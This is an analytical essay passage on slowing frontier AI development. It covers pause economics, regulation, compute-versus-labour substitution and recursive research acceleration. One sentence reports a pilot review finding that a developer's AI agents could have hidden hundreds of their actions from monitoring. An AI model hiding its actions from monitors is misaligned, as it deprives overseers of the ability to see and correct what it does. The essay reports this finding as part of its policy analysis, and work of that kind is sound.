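Amodei accepts part of this argument. He considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because of AI's benefits to medicine and science. But he thinks America's lead is large enough to allow some slowing. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

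If that range is right, American developers could all stop for three months and still be three to nine months ahead. If the lead is instead about four months, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail the best closed ones, they would be only one month ahead. The margin may be larger, because Chinese developers who copy American discoveries would have less to copy during a pause. Still, the case for a long American slowdown depends heavily on the size of a lead that nobody can measure well.

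Other opponents worry about who would enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects the leading developers to write the rules in their own favour, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The first objection is stronger because, under Amodei's proposal, an agency could extend the waiting period to punish a company the government disliked. As for the second, legal costs are unlikely to keep new companies from the frontier when compute already costs them billions of dollars a year.

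Some developers don't see a need for an industry-wide slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied as much in September, citing Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. These releases show that customers had an alternative while Anthropic and OpenAI held models back, but they don't show how fast Google's research is moving.

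### Which rules can stop a model

| Rule | Can it stop training? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not directly | Yes, in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No |
| US–China talks | No | No |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | Yes | Yes |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The developer could still train the model and sell it elsewhere, so an order would mainly cost the developer European revenue.

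The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the limit depends on the previous year's revenue, the fine would be small relative to the current spending of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.5 billion, so the maximum fine would be $135 million, a little more than one day of compute spending at the third quarter's rate. The threat of losing European customers should matter much more.

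California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's law imposes similar duties. Both laws can expose a careless developer, but neither lets an official halt a training run, and the required disclosures may not reveal much. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions. He expects required risk reports to be easy to game unless someone independent can reject them.

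The White House accord is weaker still, because a company that ignores it breaks no law. Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September 2026. It may still make later rules easier to enforce, because inspectors can't verify a pause unless they can see what a company's chips are doing. In October Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found that the company's agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Outside access can evidently uncover serious problems, but Mowshowitz finds that developers promised evaluators employee-like access and have so far given them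 less.

Talks between the United States and China are at an even earlier stage. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could help them contain an accident, but it wouldn't limit what either country trains. An agreement to limit training would need a way to check data centres in both countries, and each government would have to trust that the other had no hidden ones.

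In the United States, a binding limit on the pace of AI development would have to come from Congress. Amodei wants mandatory testing and a power to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Others want a federal law to override state rules, and this dispute could delay any bill. The three existing bills he backs are meant to restrict China's access to chips, and none would slow American developers.

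The Congress elected in November 2026 convenes in January, and voters' hostility to data centres may make its members more willing to regulate AI. But rules on where companies may build are easier to agree on than limits on how quickly they may improve their models. Trump could also veto such a limit, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override him. A binding limit therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless he changes his mind or a serious accident increases political support for one.

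### When one developer stops and its rivals don't

If the leading developer stops all work on more capable models for three months while its rivals continue at their usual pace, the best model in the world stops improving only until a rival catches up. The pause therefore delays the frontier by three months or by the length of the developer's lead, whichever is shorter.

| Lead before the pause | Delay to the frontier | Position afterwards |
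|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months behind |
| 3 months | 3 months | level |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months ahead |

Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader stopped for three months, it would probably lose most or all of its lead, but it would also delay the frontier by most of those three months. A developer can therefore achieve something by pausing alone if it is ahead and the pause isn't much longer than its lead, despite the usual objection that acting alone achieves nothing.

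Pausing also means giving up more progress than it used to. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. By that estimate, Anthropic would now lose about as much progress in a three-month pause as it would have lost in a six-month pause in late 2025.

A developer that pauses training could speed up its rivals if it rents out the chips it no longer needs, but they get no extra compute if it uses those chips for safety research and customers. At the end of 2025, adding two-thirds of Anthropic's compute to OpenAI's would have increased OpenAI's by about 45%, as much as OpenAI would otherwise have gained in just over three months if its compute was growing fourfold a year.

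The developer could earn more revenue during the pause. Anthropic used about $6.5 billion of compute for research in the third quarter of 2026. If those chips served customers instead and brought in only a dollar for each dollar of compute, far below the recent average, they would add about $6.5 billion to revenue. The developer would lose revenue later, when its next model is late. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak.

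If Anthropic lost one quarter of growth at its recent rate of 47% because of the missing model, its revenue that quarter would stay at $17 billion, about $8 billion lower than otherwise. Its compute commitments for the year to September 2027 average $17.7 billion a quarter and its other costs are nearly $8 billion, so it would be about $8.5 billion short. With savings of more than $200 billion after the listing, Anthropic can clearly afford to stop for three months. OpenAI would find it much harder, because it was already losing more than $8.5 billion each quarter.

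The closest real example to a training pause is Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Its revenue still more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. Anthropic had it easier than a developer that paused training would, because it withheld only one model and could keep selling others and doing research. But the example suggests that a developer with popular products can survive a few months without its best model.

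Investors might be less patient when growth is slow. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges them to test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. The market's first reaction to a delay is weak evidence on this question. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, but the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, so index funds had to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

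## Whether more research labour can replace compute

If power, chips, money or politics limit compute, developers could try to compensate with more research labour, the combined work of human researchers and AI agents. Agents make labour much easier to expand, because a developer can start thousands of them on chips it already has. But researchers learn what works mostly by running experiments, which use compute, so the value of extra labour depends on how much it can achieve without extra compute.

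### How labour and compute combine

Economists describe such a relationship with a production function. Suppose research output F depends on research compute K and research labour L, and all three equal 1 today:

F = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a measures the importance of compute at today's mix of inputs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^a × L^(1 − a).

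If compute stays fixed and σ is below 1, research output cannot exceed (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ)), however much labour the developer adds. The table gives compute and labour equal weight, so a is one half.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

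If labour grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, it makes little difference to output whether σ is 0.8 or 1. With a millionfold increase in labour, output would grow 14-fold if σ is 0.8 and 1,000-fold if σ is 1. No laboratory has yet expanded its labour that much without adding compute, so it is hard to settle the argument about the far future with past data.

Equal weights probably make labour look too useful. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts the weight on compute at about two-thirds, assuming that a company's spending on each input reflects what that input adds to research. OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so compute made up 59% of the total. Compute's share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their pay in shares and uses a broader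 definition of research spending. Ho and Whitfill chose a weight midway between these two figures. With a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.5 if σ is 0.5, and from 16 to 5 if σ is 0.8.

### Ten times the researchers or ten times the chips

The table compares the research output of two hypothetical laboratories that start out identical, assuming compute has a weight of two-thirds. Laboratory A gets ten times as many researchers, and Laboratory B gets ten times as many chips. Neither gets more of the other input.

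| σ | Laboratory A (researchers) | Laboratory B (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

Each researcher at Laboratory A now has a tenth as much compute as before, so they would probably plan experiments more carefully, test ideas in smaller models and spend more time making code efficient. Laboratory B could test ideas it used to skip. If σ were zero, though, its new chips would be as useless as Laboratory A's new researchers, because nobody would have time to use them. Laboratory B could also make its final training run ten times as large, which would improve its next model without any new ideas. The table leaves out this benefit, so it understates the value of chips.

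Chinese developers are the closest real equivalent to Laboratory A, since they have many skilled researchers and often about a tenth of the compute of their American rivals. Epoch AI credits one of them, DeepSeek, with notable new algorithms. It roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with a tenth of the compute that OpenAI had used for o1. But R1 came later, and most of the largest advances, including language models built on the Transformer design and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. American companies also pay more and may attract the best researchers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute. It doesn't isolate the effect of new ideas either, because companies with less compute can train on the output of rivals' models, which may cut the compute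 they need several-fold.

In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep coding agents, which gives a rough exchange rate between compute and labour. If σ is 1 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, losing 30% of compute hurts research as much as losing half the labour, so the median researcher values the agents about as highly as a doubling of the team. This is an estimate of what some extra labour is worth now, and each further doubling could be worth much less.

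Agents also need chips. If they did all the research labour and σ were 1, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would get the most research by giving a third of them to agents and two-thirds to experiments. Giving agents a larger share would slow research.

### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They reasoned that a company trying to get research done cheaply will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The size of that response reveals σ:

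ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used what cloud companies charged to rent the chips each developer was probably using.

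They estimated σ at 2.58 with raw compute as the input, so labour could easily replace compute. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments, whose size is a fixed fraction of the company's final training runs, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labour can't replace experiments at all.

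The same history can lead to opposite answers, as an invented example shows. Over several years, compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same. A company makes its training runs a thousand times larger, increases its other research compute in proportion, and hires ten times as many people.

- In raw compute, the company uses 100 times as much per employee after a tenfold fall in the relative price. That implies a σ of 2.
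- A near-frontier experiment now uses a thousand times the compute and costs 100 times as much. The company still runs the same number of them, so each employee has a tenth as many. That implies a σ of 0.5.

Which estimate is more relevant depends on whether researchers need experiments that grow with the largest models. If they can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, each experiment gets cheaper every year, and a large workforce of agents could run more of them on the same chips. If useful experiments must be close to frontier scale, they get more expensive with each new generation of models. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. They consider the data for raw compute better, but point out that controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the answer if raw compute were the right input.

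### How far to trust the estimates

The study's weakest part is its measure of experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure, that OpenAI spent a third as much on experiments as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. But Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year, which would mean the rest came to roughly nine times as much as the final runs.

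If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, σ wouldn't be affected, but the ratio probably changed as companies grew, which could distort both estimates. The problem is especially serious for the estimate based on near-frontier experiments, because a fixed ratio means that the number of experiments never changes. In effect, the estimate then depends only on whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages were higher relative to chip prices. They didn't, which is why σ came out near zero. If companies ran fewer near-frontier experiments as the price rose, the true σ is higher.

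Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wage levels to isolate outside changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

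They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1, which implies that extra labour can raise research output only up to a limit if compute is fixed. With equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour could raise output about 325-fold at most. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the limit is about 30-fold. The estimates for near-frontier experiments are more consistent with each other, but they all rest on the same fixed ratio. After allowing for errors in the data, the main estimate is also compatible with any σ up to about 0.7.

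The headcounts include sales and office staff, and Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equally capable. Almost all the labour in the data was human, so the study can't show how well a million AI agents, each working faster than a person, would substitute for chips. The two estimates mainly show that the answer depends on what counts as an experiment, and neither is reliable enough to use in a forecast.

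### Davidson's case that compute is a weak bottleneck

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion lack good data on AI, so they have borrowed estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution, from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7. With equal weights on research labour and compute, that value would mean that unlimited AI researchers could speed up algorithmic progress only five- or sixfold. Tom Davidson responds to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

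He points out that the experiments researchers need can get smaller. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. Researchers may also learn to predict how a large model will behave from tests on ever smaller ones, whereas a manufacturer can't learn to make washing machines by building tiny ones. The reply is that an experiment on an old, small model may not reveal what will help the next large one. The research on scale described below bears directly on how often that happens.

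Better researchers would also run better experiments. They could have better ideas, catch mistakes before a run starts and stop failing runs early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as their company's best one. The median guess was six times. Estimates from other industries measure the effect of hiring more workers, so they miss the gains from having better ones. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the gains from avoiding waste eventually run out. Once every experiment is well chosen, further progress requires more experiments, especially if new ideas become harder to find.

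Davidson also notes that the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, leaving enough compute for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the bottleneck, in which σ is zero and only near-frontier experiments contribute to progress, but it is less convincing against milder forms. Total experiment compute kept growing quickly, so the record doesn't show what happens when that growth stops. The world's total may also be the wrong measure, because a few leading developers could have run more near-frontier experiments as their share of the world's chips rose.

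He also notes that most of the borrowed estimates come from studies in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while automated research could change it by many powers of ten. The studies also tend to cover short periods, before companies have had time to reorganise around a newly plentiful input. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory within weeks, but they would still have to wait for results. Ho and Whitfill stress that some discoveries have to be made one after another, however many brilliant people are available.

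Davidson also considers the implied ceilings too low. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up algorithmic progress less than tenfold, and doubts even a limit of 30. Assuming equal weights on labour and compute, he concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, a σ of 0.83 would give a ceiling of only about 8, which is lower than he finds plausible, and σ would have to be 0.89 for the ceiling to reach 30. He bases his view of what is plausible on reasoning about the work and talking to AI researchers, and nobody has measured the ceiling.

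Davidson gives most weight to the argument that AI can improve by several routes, and that it's enough for one of them to work without compute-heavy experiments. Researchers might extrapolate from small tests, design much better experiments, build better software around existing models or use those models to produce better training data. In the production function, research is limited by its scarcest input, whereas Davidson expects developers to switch to whichever route makes the best use of plentiful labour. But he only suggests that these routes might work, and doesn't show how far any of them could go on fixed compute. Producing data and testing new software also require chips.

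Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Making up for slower chip deliveries would require much less. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 63% faster on a logarithmic scale to offset the fall. A laboratory could manage that for a time with a research ceiling of 5, but not with a ceiling of 1.5.

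### Improvements that pay only at large scale

Some algorithms save a larger share of compute in large models than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) looked for such effects after failing to reproduce an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers removed a small Transformer's modern features one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most features each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes since the older LSTM networks, including the Transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and two further techniques brought the total to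 76, still nearly 300 times too small.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder. Extending the trend to a typical large run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gave these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
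| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes they included | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Better data or many small improvements might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000.

This matters for a slowdown because gains from growing compute can be mistaken for gains from new ideas. Suppose a method's advantage over its predecessor doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency measured against the old method rises by about 52% a year without any new discovery. If compute only doubles each year, efficiency rises by 23%, and if compute is fixed, it doesn't rise. Extra researchers can replace that lost growth only by finding something new. If much of the usual threefold annual improvement in efficiency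 is of this kind, losing half of all compute delays capabilities by closer to six months than three.

Gundlach and colleagues add that the rate of progress depends on the starting point. A series of ever larger modern Transformers seems to gain 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing after an initial doubling when compared with slightly simpler Transformers. The second comparison is the relevant one for a developer that already uses Transformers, so it can't count on the 63% rate continuing.

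The 88% comes from extrapolating a trend that starts with runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP to more than a million times that compute. One H100 could finish such a run in 25 seconds at 40% of its peak rate. A modest error in the slope would change the result greatly, and Gundlach's team concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed published results instead of running new experiments, found that changes in how performance scales with compute had contributed little. Its data include much larger models, but in published results compute and time rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

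A figure from Cunningham and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that most gains depend on scale. They report that the training needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the performance target stayed the same, so growing scale can't explain the gain. Some of it may come from better use of each chip, since their measure is based on training time, and GPT-2 may have been an inefficient starting point. But this looks like substantial progress that benefits small models too.

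Scale-dependent methods are harder to discover with limited compute because they may look unremarkable in a small test. Gundlach's team think some useful algorithms may even do worse than existing ones until the models are large. Yet their study found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale using models that are tiny by modern standards. Although it helped that they knew what to look for, the result suggests that researchers can detect some scale effects by training several small models and comparing the slopes of their scaling curves, without any run near the frontier.

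### How long a slowdown would delay AI

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues that month-long tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029 comes from a model with no role for labour. In their model, the growth rate of AI's time horizon is:

g(horizon) = b × [g(training compute) + r × g(experiment compute)]

The first term in brackets is the direct effect of larger runs, and the second is the improvement in algorithms that experiments produce. Halving the growth of both kinds of compute halves both terms, so it halves the growth of the time horizon whatever the values of b and r. The value of b is about 0.45, estimated from the Llama and Qwen models, so ten times the training compute lengthens the time horizon 2.8-fold if the algorithms don't change.

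The forecast assumes that OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The slowdown most delays AI that can do longer tasks or work more reliably, because more of the progress needed comes after growth slows. It delays systems that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by seven years, and those that complete them half the time by four. There is also weak evidence that each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last. Accounting for this would increase the delay for systems that can do week-long tasks from two years to seven.

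Past data can't confirm that compute causes all this growth, because the number of researchers rose steadily alongside compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025. The dates are also becoming outdated, because METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest that progress has sped up since then. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, predicted a milder effect. It expected more investment in algorithms to partly make up for limits on compute, and AI to automate much of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

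Whitfill's team also tested a version with labour, using a σ of 1. When compute growth halved and staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, growth in time horizons fell by about 45% instead of 50%. They gave labour two-thirds of the weight, citing Ho and Whitfill, who give that weight to compute instead. Correcting this apparent mix-up raises the 45% figure only to about 48%.

The weights matter much more for whether labour could replace the missing compute. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. In the same model, to keep capabilities improving at the old pace, research labour would have to grow about 7-fold a year with a weight of two-thirds, and about 57-fold a year with a weight of one-third. The text that coding agents produced for OpenAI's researchers did grow 56-fold in seven months, but that doesn't amount to a 56-fold increase in labour, and the growth would have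 to continue every year. If σ is below 1, even sustained growth in labour would eventually not be enough.

### Experiments that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. They propose three kinds:

- Give researchers different compute budgets at random and compare how much each group improves its algorithms.
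- Take algorithms that work in small training runs and test how often they also work in large ones.
- Vary algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much past progress came from better data.

Varying compute alone would show how much compute matters today. To measure σ, an experimenter would also have to vary labour, for example by giving some teams ten times as many agents. With equal weights, the production function predicts how much each team gains when its compute doubles:

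| σ | Gain for an ordinary team | Gain for a team with ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 83% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2.58 | 47% | 17% |

If extra chips help the larger team more than the smaller one, labour and compute are complements and a bottleneck is likely. If they help it less, agents' labour is already replacing some experiments. An outside group could run such a trial on small models, though someone would have to judge how much each improvement is worth. Showing that the results hold at the frontier would take frontier-sized training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

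## Whether automated research can speed itself up on fixed compute

AI agents differ from human researchers in that AI research can improve them. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable agents get more research done, and that research leads to still better algorithms. If each round of research makes a larger one possible, a developer that can't get more chips could still speed up its research. If it doesn't, this feedback helps for a while, but progress slows unless the developer adds people or compute.

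### Why full automation isn't enough

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the number of automated researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers. The return to research is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If the return is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.4 times as much research as the one before, so it takes 19% longer even with twice as many researchers. If the return is 1.2, each doubling takes only 1.8 times as much research, so it takes 11% less time.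 If the first doubling takes eight months, the fifth would take 16 months at a return of 0.8 and five months at 1.2.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. So progress might slow even for a developer that had automated all its research.

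### The condition for acceleration

The loop can also accelerate before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this, and a simplified version of their derivation takes four steps. In it, A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, which combines people, agents and experiments.

1. Efficiency grows at a rate proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β. More effort speeds up progress (λ), but each advance makes the next one harder to find (β).
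2. A 1% rise in A raises the capability of AI models by p%.
3. A 1% rise in capability raises R by q%.
4. A 1% rise in A therefore changes the growth rate of A by (λ × q × p − β)%.

Progress speeds up if λ × q × p is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition:

(λ/β) × q × p > 1

In words, the return to research, times the response of research effort to capability, times the response of capability to efficiency, must exceed 1.

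When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the two effects in step 1 cancel out. The return to research then equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the return 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model trained with twice the compute scores about 4.5 points higher. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, which makes p about 6.5 in their units (4.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). In the same units, q is roughly the share by which one more point on the index raises research effort. The condition becomes:

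1 × q × 6.5 > 1, so q > 0.15

Each point must therefore add at least 15% to research effort. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency also double research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, the upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

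Nobody has measured q directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which is too little.

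The strength of the loop, s, is the product of the three numbers in the condition, or about 0.56 at 9% a point. If s is below 1, the loop can't accelerate by itself, but it amplifies growth from added staff and compute. If both keep growing at steady rates, capability eventually grows 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would without the loop. The table applies this formula to several readings of the evidence, with the return to research held at 1.

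| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | Speed of progress compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| Twofold | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| Fourfold | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| Fourfold for labour only, with a weight of one-third | 3% | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| Fourfold, all of it in the last eight points | 17% | 1.13 | speeds up by itself |

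The gains of 1.4-fold and twofold come from METR's survey of technical workers, and self-reports like these are unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. If two-thirds of the weight is on compute, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, that figure overstates the gain in research even if it is right for labour. On the other hand, the latest points have probably added more than the 16-point average, because agents were of little use to researchers until recently.

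Companies' spending offers a separate check. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget sensibly, q equals the share it spends on running agents multiplied by γ, which measures how well better agents substitute for more agents. Older data put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, agents would have to take up more than half of all research spending to meet the condition, and at 0.15 even the whole budget wouldn't be enough. If agents took up 10% of OpenAI's research spending, each point would add at most 3%. But spending probably understates what agents are worth, judging by OpenAI's survey of its researchers.

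A loop weaker than 1 also doesn't protect a developer from a slowdown in compute. It multiplies growth from outside, so if the growth of all outside inputs halves, the pace of progress eventually halves too. Keeping the old pace would take a stronger loop, such as one whose strength rose from 0.5 to 0.75, which would multiply outside growth by four instead of two.

### How the threshold moves

The 15% threshold depends on two growth rates that researchers know only roughly. The table shows how it changes.

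| Annual growth in efficiency | Annual growth in research effort | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 15% |

The estimate of tenfold efficiency growth comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who in 2026 counted improvements at every stage of making a model. If he is right and research effort only triples each year, the threshold falls to 7%, and the reported 9% exceeds it.

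But that combination is hard to defend, because anyone who relies on Claude's fourfold gain in research effort to pass the test also has to count that gain among the research inputs. The 9% assumes the gain took about 14 months, which is more than a threefold increase a year. If staff and experiment compute also tripled each year, total research effort grew about tenfold a year, and the threshold returns to 15%. That threshold may be somewhat too strict, because efficiency takes time to respond to a jump in effort.

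The 6.5 is uncertain too, especially if compute stops growing. It is based on the assumption that better algorithms work as well as more compute, but some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms beyond a certain quality are useless until training runs get bigger. A loop on fixed compute would then stall however clever the agents were. More optimistically, they suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers and their agents would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

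### Tadepalli's two tests

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, separates two kinds of improvement that a single measure of AI ability combines. He uses "capability" for the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" for how much work each chip does on those tasks. In his model, a software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, agents finish their own tasks ever faster and then wait for people to do the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a version of this problem at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, unlimited AI labour can raise research output at most about sixfold if people are still needed for half of all tasks, and about 370-fold if they are needed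 for a tenth.

If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets fewer AI workers. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI workers those chips can run, much as population growth adds human workers.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and both must exceed 1.

| | How he estimates it | Central estimate | 95% interval |
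|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Growth in time horizons due to software, and how work is spread over long and short tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | AI gets 2.5 times as efficient a year, while research staff grow 2.4-fold | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The capability estimate depends on the share of research work that consists of very long tasks. Tadepalli infers that share from just 15 METR tasks that take people more than four hours. METR designed those tasks to test AI and didn't sample them from researchers' actual work.

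The return on efficiency is the closer of the two to 1, and a fall of about 7% would put it below. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The 49% mostly reflects disagreement about how quickly efficiency is growing. The prices of open models imply that the computing needed to run an AI at a given level of performance falls about 3.2-fold a year, but one estimate that counts only gains independent of scale puts efficiency growth at 9% a year. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

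### What happens when experiments count

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that agents run on. He explicitly leaves out compute for experiments and training, so we can't tell from his 49% figure whether either is a bottleneck.

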